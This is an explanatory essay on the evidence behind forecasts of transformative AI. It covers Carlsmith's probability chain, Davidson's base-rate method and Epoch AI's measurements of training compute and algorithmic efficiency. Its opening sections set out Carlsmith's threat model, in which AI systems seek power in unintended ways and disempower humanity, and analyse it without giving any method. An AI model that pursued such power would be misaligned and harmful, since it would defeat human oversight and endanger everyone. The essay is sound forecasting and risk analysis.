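# How far forecasts of transformative AI rest on measured trends

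## The timelines premise and what would count as support for it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability or influence. One common level is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Another is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do nearly any cognitive task as well as a person. Forecasters draw on measurements of the computation that goes into AI systems, tests of the systems' abilities, comparisons with the human brain, surveys, and their own opinions. The forecasts matter to people who study the risks of AI because the chance of a catastrophe before a given year depends on whether the dangerous kind of AI can exist by then. Estimates of that chance therefore include a timelines premise, which is the claim that transformative AI, or whichever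 system the author has in mind, will be possible, or built, by a stated year.

### Carlsmith's premise and his reviewers

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks the case for concern into six premises about the period up to 2070 and assigns each a probability. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. The report is about what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power (scientific research, military strategy, hacking, persuasion), make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand how gaining or losing power over people would affect those plans.

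1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, yet still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
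5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss in the value of the future open to humanity (95%).

Each probability after the 65% assumes that the earlier premises hold, so they multiply: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 comes to 0.051, or about 5%. If the timelines premise were certain, the product would be 0.079, or about 8%. If the other five probabilities stay the same, evidence for the timelines premise can therefore raise the risk by at most about half, while evidence against it could lower the risk to nearly zero.

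The other five numbers might well change too, though. Carlsmith remarks, while discussing how hard alignment will be, that fifty years is a long time to make progress on it. Anyone who expects APS systems in ten years should presumably be more pessimistic about alignment than he was, and the 8% would then be too low. He is also uncertain about all these figures. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and in May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had gone above 10%. A change of mind about dates is unlikely to explain all of that increase, because certainty about dates would only have raised the original product to 8%.

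Carlsmith says little about where the 65% comes from. He refers readers to three Open Philanthropy investigations and lists some "quick data points". His colleague Ajeya Cotra's model starts from the computation in a human brain and extrapolates the growth of machine learning, and it yields more than 65% for transformative AI by 2070. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median forecaster in April 2021 gave a 54% chance of human-machine parity by 2040 and expected the first publicly known AGI in 2038. A 2017 survey asked experts how likely machines were to do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2066, and their answers were more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on the wording of the question. Carlsmith advises against putting much weight on the survey's specific numbers, because the answers contradict one another.

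None of these forecasts is about APS systems. Carlsmith treats transformative AI as a description of the effect he is trying to predict, and AGI as a more demanding standard than his own, which he deliberately set low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening. If a weaker target tends to arrive before a stronger one, then AGI forecasts should, if anything, give dates that are too late for APS systems. Carlsmith does not make this adjustment. In his closing section he writes that the 65% "comes centrally from my own subjective forecast of the trajectory of AI progress", which he does not set out, and he invites readers who disagree to use their own number. He defends only a lower bound, since anything below about 10% strikes him as "weirdly confident".

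Twelve reviewers of the report gave their own probabilities. For the timelines premise, these range from 10%, from the philosopher David Wallace, to more than 99%, from an anonymous academic computer scientist. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave 25%, Ben Garfinkel 30% and Nate Soares 85%. The median is 70%, close to Carlsmith's own figure. With Carlsmith's other five numbers unchanged, Wallace's figure gives a catastrophe risk of 0.8% and the computer scientist's gives nearly 8%.

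The reviewers differ tenfold on the timelines premise, but their estimates of overall risk run from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a spread of over six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Timing accounts for at most one of these. The anonymous computer scientist, who was the most confident that the technology would arrive, put the overall risk below 0.001%. David Thorstad, another philosopher, thought APS systems 75% likely and gave the lowest overall risk of anyone. The reviewers disagree mostly about what happens after the systems exist. Still, forecasters have gathered more data on the timelines premise than on any other, so it is the best place to find out how far data can support an estimate of this sort.

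*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) states the premise more loosely, listing as a precondition that the relevant systems will arrive "in the not-too-distant future". This is easier to accept than a claim about 2070 but harder to prove wrong, so a stated year is more useful.

### Three grounds for a probability

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic that a figure like 65% is justified.

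An inductive estimate rests on past observations. A car insurer, for example, sets prices by how often similar drivers have crashed. Those drivers are the reference class, and the estimate is good only if they closely resemble the new customer. A deductive estimate comes from a model of the world that the forecaster and the audience both trust, so it doesn't require past examples of the event. A subjective estimate is the forecaster's own judgement, with no method that others can check. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind "feelings dressed up as numbers". Carlsmith's 65% is subjective by his own description, though some of the work that shaped it is inductive or deductive.

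Narayanan and Kapoor object that inductive forecasts of extinction caused by AI have no reference class to draw on. They allow that this is a matter of degree. Past tosses are an excellent guide to a coin, and past accidents are a good enough guide for car insurance, though one dataset might give an answer 20% different from another. Geopolitical events are harder to forecast, though Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, thinks that even the collapse of the Soviet Union belongs to classes of comparable events. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction caused by AI much harder still. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of them bears on the two main questions, which are whether anyone can develop superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of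 it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's example of deduction done well is the forecasting of asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how frequency falls as energy rises and extend that relation to impacts too big and rare to have been observed. They can also estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. This works because the system is purely physical. In the nearest equivalent in AI forecasting, forecasters assume that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a human brain, and then assume a figure for how much computation a brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor judge these assumptions "far more tenuous" than the asteroid ones, and add that they do not help settle whether anyone would lose control of the system.

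This critique applies less strongly to the timelines premise, because it targets estimates of the probability of extinction, and the arrival of a technology is a more ordinary sort of event. History offers plenty of machines that people set out to build and eventually built, along with some that they never managed to build. One of the critique's strongest arguments also loses its force here. It holds that track records cannot expose a forecaster who exaggerates tiny risks, since under the standard logarithmic score it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to tell a perfect forecaster from one who is equally good but never goes below 1%. But the dispute over APS systems is between probabilities like 10% and 90%, and a modest number of resolved questions can separate forecasters who differ by that much, provided the questions are similar enough and somebody is willing to wait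 for the answers.

Defenders of forecasting reply more broadly that everyone makes claims about the future anyway. A writer who calls a risk "negligible" is also making a forecast, but readers will interpret the word differently and no event can clearly contradict it. Nuclear escalation has hardly any reference class either, yet governments must still think about how different moves would change the odds. Defenders also point to cases where numerical forecasts did well, such as a Metaculus question opened on 11 December 2021 about whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Its forecasters put the probability at 34% by 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while some published commentary was still ruling out an invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February.

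This is a good defence of writing numbers down, but a much weaker defence of any particular number for 2070, because the Ukraine forecasters could count troops and their question resolved within three months. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that trained forecasters do well in geopolitics, but they object that training cannot help where there is little evidence to work on. The argument therefore depends on how much evidence there is about when transformative AI will arrive.

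One forecast can mix all three grounds, so it helps to classify its ingredients rather than the whole forecast. An ingredient is *measured* if someone observed it by a stated method, such as counting the operations in a particular training run. It is *fitted* if someone estimated it by fitting a chosen curve to observations. For example, a yearly growth rate might come from a straight line through several training runs. An ingredient is *judged* if the forecaster supplied it because no data determine it. A forecast has inductive support to the extent that measured and fitted ingredients, drawn from past frequencies or trends, determine the answer. There are two ways to get from such ingredients to a date.

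### A date from a base rate

The simpler way ignores what AI systems can do. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field. Each year this person hears only how much research effort and computation went into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet, which Davidson defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Davidson asks what this person should believe about the coming decades.

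Davidson starts from a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the past N days. The rule amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and taking the share of successes, which gives (N + 1)/(N + 2). For AGI, the record at the end of 2020 was 64 years of failure. Adding the two imaginary trials makes one success in 66, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a cumulative 20% chance over the sixteen years to 2036.

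But the same rule, applied when the field was founded, would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within one year and a 91% chance within ten. Large research projects hardly ever succeed that quickly. Davidson addresses this by starting with more imaginary failures. He keeps the single imaginary success and picks a first-trial probability *p*, the chance one would have given to success in the first year. The number of imaginary failures is then 1/*p* − 1, which is 299 when *p* = 1/300.

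After *n* real failures the chance of success in the next year is 1/(1/*p* + *n*). To find the chance of failing in every one of the next *m* years, multiply the yearly chances of failure; each numerator cancels the denominator before it, and what remains is (1/*p* − 1 + *n*)/(1/*p* − 1 + *n* + *m*). Subtracting from one gives the probability of at least one success:

P = *m* / (1/*p* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

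With *p* = 1/300, *n* = 64 and *m* = 16, this is 16/379, or 4.2% by 2036, which matches Davidson's table. Setting *m* to 50 extends the estimate to 2070, Carlsmith's year, and gives 50/413, or about 12%. Other first-trial probabilities give very different answers.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% | 43% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 31% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 23% |
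| 1/300 | 4.2% | 12% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 4.5% |

Almost everything therefore depends on *p*, which Davidson estimates from four reference classes. He puts the most trust in ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists eleven examples, with a median completion time of 75 years, and derives a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50, though he concedes that a list of successes is a biased sample. Technologies that transformed work and society are so rare that they suggest a ceiling of about 1/130. He derives another ceiling, somewhere between 1/100 and 1/300, by assuming that scientific fields were pursuing about ten transformative technologies in 2020 and that the method should not predict that many of them will arrive within a decade. Mathematical conjectures have the best data, with about one unsolved conjecture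 in 170 resolved each year, but Davidson ranks this class last because he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300, and says that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

The inductive argument from base rates is therefore open to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. The 64 years without AGI are a matter of record, and the rate at which conjectures are solved is measured, but Davidson uses judgment to choose the reference classes and their weights, as he acknowledges.

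He then varies what counts as a trial. Instead of a calendar year it can be a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, or a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. Because he expected both quantities to grow fast, many more trials would fit into the years before 2036, and the central estimate goes from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computation. This is where fitted trends enter a method that otherwise has little use for them. For his final answer Davidson gives each definition an initial weight of 30%, puts the last 10% on the possibility that AGI is impossible, and allows some chance that serious work began only around 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. The result is 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%.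 He set the weights by intuition. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the method from a research group that tracks AI trends, adds a figure of about 11% by 2050. (The guide also gives the first-trial probability as 4%. That is a slip: Davidson's is 1/300, and 4% is the calendar-year result for 2036.)

Carlsmith's 65% by 2070 looks high compared with these results. In the calendar-year version, with one imaginary success and a start in 1956, no first-trial probability *p* gives a figure that high. Even *p* = 1 gives only 50/114, or 44%. Davidson's high-end estimate for 2100 is 35%. Carlsmith names Davidson's report among the investigations behind his view, but his estimate is much closer to Cotra's. Replacing the 65% in Carlsmith's chain with Davidson's 12% lowers the risk of catastrophe from 5% to about 1%.

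That does not make 65% wrong, because Davidson's framework deliberately ignores how close today's systems are to AGI and how fast they are approaching it. He notes that some people will regard this as the most important evidence there is. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems then fell far short of AGI. The omission also means that progress in AI does not affect his estimate. If 2026 ends without AGI in his sense, *n* becomes 70, *m* becomes 44, and the probability for 2070 drops from 12.1% to 10.7%, whatever AI systems learned to do in the preceding six years. His method is best read as an estimate of what to believe before looking at the technology. Someone who ends up at 65% needs to explain what evidence from the technology led them there.

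### A date from a trend and a threshold

The other route does look at the technology. It takes a quantity that has been growing steadily, names a level of that quantity at which transformative AI would become possible, and works out when the growth will get there. If the present level is C and it multiplies by *g* every year, then after *t* years it stands at C × *g*^*t*. Set that equal to the required level R, take logarithms, and

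years = log(R / C) / log(*g*)

Most forecasts of this kind use some version of training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, meaning that developers need fewer FLOP to reach the same performance. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. The threshold R, or compute requirement, is the effective compute that the forecaster assumes would be enough to train transformative AI.

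Suppose the requirement is a million times the present level. The table shows how long it would take to reach that level at three illustrative growth rates, and how long it would take if the requirement were a thousand times higher still.

| Growth per year | Gap of six orders of magnitude | Gap of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 34 years | 51 years |
| 4x | 10 years | 15 years |
| 10x | 6 years | 9 years |

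When growth is fast, even a huge mistake about what transformative AI requires moves the forecast date by only a few years. A requirement a thousand times larger adds five years at 4x annual growth and three years at 10x, so two forecasters could disagree by that much and still give dates in the same decade. This is the method's most attractive feature, but it depends entirely on the growth continuing. At 1.5x a year the same difference adds seventeen years, and if growth stops short of the requirement, the method gives no date.

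Of the three ingredients, the present level is measured, if developers publish it or outsiders can reconstruct it by a stated method. The growth rate is fitted, because someone has chosen which models and years to include and what shape of curve to use. Extending the curve into the future also requires a judgement that the causes of past growth will keep operating. The requirement is judged, because nobody can measure the computation used to train a transformative AI system that does not exist. Cotra estimated it from biological anchors, which are estimates of the computation in a brain, a human lifetime of learning, or the whole of evolution, or of the information in the genome.

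A forecaster who is unsure of the requirement assigns probabilities to a range of values and uses them to calculate a probability of arrival by each year. Suppose the forecaster thinks the gap is between three and twelve orders of magnitude, with all values equally likely. Ten years of growth at 4x a year covers six orders of magnitude, which includes three of the nine in the range, so the probability of arrival within ten years is one third. At 10x a year, ten years cover ten orders of magnitude, and the probability is 78%. The fitted trend determines how much of the range is covered in ten years, but the range itself is the forecaster's own assumption.

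The calculation works like the asteroid one that Narayanan and Kapoor admire. It fits a relation to many observed cases, extends it beyond them, and compares the result with a threshold. But physics fixes the relation between an asteroid's size and its frequency, whereas the growth of training compute depends on what companies choose to spend and can manage to build. Estimates of the energy that would wreck the planet's climate are also better founded than estimates of the compute that would transform its economy. The trend half of the AI calculation can still have merit. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues argue that some of its inputs have real predictive value because hardware economics drives the compute trends, investors have put their own money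 behind them, and scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's compute and its performance, have held up empirically. They also warn that the field has no resolved forecasts for calibrating any of its methods.

The choice of target can matter as much as the choice of method. Sarma and colleagues note that in one large survey the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap comes from the definition alone. Forecasts based on a compute requirement have the same problem, since each definition of the target would need its own requirement.

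Some forecasters extrapolate what AI systems can do, without using compute at all. They usually measure this with the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete the tasks that an AI system is predicted to complete half the time. They estimate the horizon's doubling time from a curve fitted to its growth, then multiply it by the number of doublings still needed to get the waiting time. Going from a horizon of eight hours to one of about 2,000 hours, a working year, takes eight doublings, which is under three years if each takes four months and nearly five if each takes seven. A system's horizon is closer than a FLOP count to what people mean by transformative AI, but forecasters still need a threshold. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone it calls the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than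 its AI coding tools. Measurements of task length don't by themselves show how long a horizon that would take.

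## Measured growth in training compute

Forecasting from a compute trend requires knowing the current level of training compute, which developers often don't publish. Most of the available figures are therefore estimates by outsiders, mainly Epoch AI.

### Reconstructing a training run

One way to reconstruct a run starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × training time

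Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, for 100 days at 35% utilization. Together the chips could perform 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second, and they achieve 7 × 10^18. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run uses about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

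The other way is to count the operations the model's design requires. For a typical language model, the count is roughly 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) × the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The six comes from about two FLOP per parameter per token to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. A model with a trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens of text would also need 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the group's guide to filling gaps in its database, recommends this method where the details are available, since the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilization.

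For that guess, Epoch AI takes 30–50% as typical of large runs, which gives 5 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP in the example above. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended 30% for language models and 40% for other models, but said they were unsure. Anyone who knows which chip the developer used can look up its peak speed, although that depends on how precisely the chip stores its numbers. The developers of a medical model called MedBERT reported one week on one chip but not the precision, which alone could change the answer by a factor of four. The largest errors arise when a developer doesn't give the number of chips or the length of the run, and an estimator has to rely on rumour or on what similar companies were doing at the time.

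Epoch AI grades its training compute estimates by how precise it thinks they are. It has 90% confidence that a "confident" estimate is within a factor of 3 of the true value in either direction, a "likely" one within 10 and a "speculative" one within 31. It grades its GPT-4 estimate as speculative because the evidence about the model's chips and training time is secondhand. The central estimate is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the 90% range runs from about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26. At 4x growth a year, training compute takes about two and a half years to grow by a factor of 31.

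When there aren't even rumours about a model's training compute, Epoch AI sometimes infers it from benchmark scores. It fits curves to the scores of models whose compute it knows, then uses the curves to estimate the new model's compute from its score. Using these estimates to show that more compute improves scores would be circular, so Epoch AI flags them for exclusion from such analyses.

### The growth rate and its components

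These errors affect the estimated growth rate less than they affect the estimate for any single model. Training compute grew about 4x a year between 2010 and 2024, or several hundred million times in total, so a tenfold error in one model's estimate barely changes the rate. If estimators set utilization too low by the same factor for every model, their compute estimates are too low but the growth rate is unaffected. An error that grows or shrinks over time would distort the rate. For instance, utilization may have been rising by about 1.1x a year, though Epoch AI has figures for only 22 models.

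Epoch AI published its main analysis in 2024, using three times as many compute estimates as it had in 2022. The analysis covers "notable" models, which are highly cited, set a record on a recognised benchmark, are historically important or have many users. The measured growth rate depends on which of these models are included.

| Models | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x (3.7–4.6) |
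| All notable models, recent years only | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x (1.5–11.8) |
| Ten largest at any time | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x (4.9–5.7) |
| Ten largest, after a slowdown around 2018 | to May 2024 | 4.2x (3.6–4.9) |
| The same, with two AlphaGo systems included | to May 2024 | 3.3x (2.8–4.1) |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x (7.4–12.2) |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x (3.1–7.3) |

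The figure of "4 to 5 times a year" is Epoch AI's summary of this table, so it involves some judgment. Epoch AI attributes the 9.5x for language models to a young field catching up with the largest systems of other kinds. It left out two AlphaGo systems, which play the board game Go, because most of their compute went into simulating games. For the ten largest models, a bent line fit better than a straight one in all 1,000 random resamplings of the data, but the position of the bend varied, and Epoch AI isn't confident about what caused the bend. Perhaps developers had plenty of spare computing capacity to grow into before 2018, and then needed dedicated clusters.

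Later figures are similar. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* (2025) reports that training compute for frontier models has grown 4.8x a year since 2020. The database then held more than 900 notable models and about 400 compute estimates. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports growth of 4.4x a year since 2010.

Epoch AI also tested its growth rate of 4x a year against known models. GPT-3, from May 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Growth of 4x a year from there would put the largest model at 10^25 FLOP when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and at 4 × 10^25 when Google announced Gemini Ultra that December. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models are 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 4x rate was estimated from data that include these models. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have got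 3.2x a year from one set and 6.9x from another, and projections for December 2023 at those two rates differ by a factor of fifteen. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, provides a fairer test. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which implies growth of 4.3x a year since GPT-3, within the range Epoch AI had published a year before.

Epoch AI has also broken down the growth since 2018 into three factors. The number of chips per run rose 1.69x a year, the length of runs 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Multiplied together, the three factors give 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x Epoch AI gets by fitting training compute directly. The two figures differ because developers disclose different facts about different models, so each trend comes from a different subset.

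*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs has risen 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. This is amortized cost, which counts only the share of the chips' working life that a run uses, so it rises with both the number of chips and the length of the run. Chips multiplied by days grew 2.6x a year in the physical breakdown, close to the growth in cost. The cost of using a chip for a day therefore stayed roughly constant, while the computation a chip did in a day grew about 1.4x a year. *The 2030 Compute Landscape* (Heffernan) reports a similar Epoch AI figure, a 49% annual gain in performance per dollar since 2023. On these numbers, about three-fifths of the growth in training compute comes from companies choosing to spend more, and the rest from getting more computation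 for the money.

Data on AI supercomputers offer a partial check on the measured growth in training compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues published in April 2025, covers more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI summarises the main result as 2.5x annual growth in computational performance, with power needs and hardware costs doubling each year. In the breakdown of training runs, more chips and faster chips together account for growth of 2.4x a year. The two datasets agree well, but they aren't wholly independent because Epoch AI compiled both.

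Training compute has grown faster than the computing power of training clusters because runs have also become longer, but Epoch AI thinks runs are unlikely to last much more than a year. If runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow at about the same rate as cluster computing power, unless developers build clusters faster or spread one run over several clusters, as they did for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Closing a gap of six orders of magnitude takes 15 years at 2.5x growth a year and 10 years at 4x.

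### Why the series became harder to read

In July 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, by then a year old. Had the largest run kept growing 4x per year, it would have reached 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Either no developer had trained anything that big, or one had and outsiders couldn't tell. Epoch AI has long pressed for disclosure, and in *Please Report Your Compute* it asked researchers to publish their training compute routinely.

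Another difficulty, besides secrecy, is that the best model is no longer reliably the one with the most training compute. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) judges that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year.

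Training has two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. In post-training, developers adjust it further, increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Until late 2024, pre-training typically used a hundred times as much compute as post-training. Then researchers found methods for training "reasoning" models that made extra post-training very productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that developers could now cut pre-training tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched by one that costs $20 million to pre-train and the same $2 million to post-train. OpenAI was short of time and of compute for experiments, so it applied the methods to a smaller model.

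The same was true of other developers. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, whereas growth of 5x a year would have produced a more than fiftyfold increase. Some models kept up with the trend, but the largest were not always the best. Over that period, a forecast extrapolated from the largest runs would have differed more than tenfold from one extrapolated from the runs behind the best models. Epoch AI expected the gap to narrow because post-training compute was growing so quickly that it would soon match pre-training compute, after which developers would have to enlarge the whole run again.

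Post-training is also harder to measure. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model over and over, which uses the chips less efficiently than pre-training does. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilization of 15–35% for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, it assumes 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix, so the hardware formula could be off by a factor of several even when the chips and the dates are known. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it's also unclear whether the large model's compute should count towards the small one's total.

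The final training run is a small part of what companies spend on research. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final runs with each company's total spending on research and development compute. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute, against $216 million at Z.ai and $141 million at MiniMax, so the pattern holds across very different sizes, though it rests on three companies and wide error margins. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even with a smaller final run. A forecaster could reasonably argue that total compute is what matters, but no one has a series for it going back to 2010.

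### Substitutes for the missing estimates

The best-documented figures for 2026 come from company accounts. Anthropic reported in its IPO prospectus that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, the amended prospectus put the increase over the first nine months at $14.4 billion, or 329%. That implies spending of $18.8 billion over the nine months and about $9.8 billion in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates "nearly $10 billion" for the same quarter, with Anthropic's spending growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x.

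These totals cover every use of the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier, and that training, research and internal use took at least 66%. By contrast, OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and running models for users, after research had the larger share the year before. Multiplying the totals by a fixed fraction therefore won't give training compute. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split or what mix of chips it uses.

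Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates computing capacity from disclosures such as data-centre power. OpenAI reported about 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew faster than its power, about seventeenfold over those two years, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The estimate for the end of 2025 is the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Google DeepMind's interval, 1.0 to 2.5 million, is too wide to show which of the two had more.

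Computing capacity limits training compute. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak, the speed used in the worked example, and OpenAI had 87 times as many chips as that example assumes. If it had used all of them for one 100-day run at the same utilization, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the training compute of Grok 4. This capacity would allow a large jump in training compute, but it isn't evidence that one has happened.

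Industry-wide figures measure training compute less directly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5x a year since 2024. An article in Russian, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), describes an Epoch AI comparison of all the chips sold by mid-2025 with all those sold by mid-2026. Peak computing power rose 2.6x, while the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6x (90% interval 4.2x to 5.1x). Epoch AI defines that capacity as the number of requests the chips could serve at once when each involves a long stored context and a little new text. Serving such requests depends heavily on memory and the links between chips, where Nvidia's latest chips had improved most. One of these chips achieved about half the predicted throughput when Epoch AI tested it on a real model. The 4.6x figure indicates growth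 in how many AI systems companies could run at once. It doesn't measure growth in the size of training runs, although reinforcement learning also consists mostly of running models and would gain from the same improvements.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the perplexity of its models before post-training, which gives indirect evidence of training compute. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, but that scores improved a great deal between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. This fits Epoch AI's expectation that OpenAI would return to larger training runs. But better data and more efficient algorithms also reduce perplexity, so nobody can calculate training FLOP from it.

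Nearly all the estimates of training compute, and most of the substitutes, come from Epoch AI. Andrew Lohn's 2023 analysis, which found that growth slowed after about 2017, also used Epoch AI's data. Sarma and colleagues recommend independent testing of the compute-based forecasting models, and the data used in those models would benefit from it too.

Good evidence shows that training compute grew up to 2025, although the individual runs are measured with varying accuracy and the growth rate is fitted to them. For 2026, there is good evidence on spending and capacity but poor evidence on the runs themselves. These uncertainties move a forecast by a few years. If the gap is six orders of magnitude, and before any allowance for algorithmic efficiency, closing it would take about eight years at Epoch AI's rate of 5.3x a year for the ten largest models since 2010, and nearly twelve at its rate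 of 3.3x a year for the period after 2018. Misjudging the present level by a factor of ten adds or removes 1.7 years at 4x a year. But the gap of six orders of magnitude is an assumption, and no amount of data on past training runs can show whether the real gap is three orders of magnitude or twelve.

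## Measured gains in algorithmic efficiency

Gains in algorithmic efficiency would shorten those eight to twelve years. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from under 2x to nearly 60x a year.

### Holding performance fixed

Algorithmic efficiency can't be counted directly, as chips can. A model's test score rises when its developer finds a better method, but also when the developer uses more compute. Equal gains in score can also represent different amounts of progress. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that rising from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is far more impressive than rising from 89% to 94%. Both are gains of five points, but the first removes nearly every error and the second only about half.

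Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, chose one level of performance and counted the FLOP that each generation of methods needed to reach it. Later researchers did the same with different performance levels and models, but most had to estimate how well an old method would have performed with more compute than anyone had used with it.

### Retraining to a fixed score

Hernandez and Brown chose as the level to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current interest in neural networks. AlexNet's top five predictions included the right label for 79.1% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection. Hernandez and Brown retrained open-source versions of later networks, with little tuning, until each one matched that score. The most efficient network of 2019 needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet. Over seven years, that is an efficiency gain of about 1.7x a year,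 or a halving of the compute every 16 months.

The 44x figure leaves little to dispute because the compute in each run is measured, though small choices did affect it. Changing how the size of the training adjustments shrank over a run often changed a network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. AlexNet also nearly reached its final score after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30x, or 1.6x a year.

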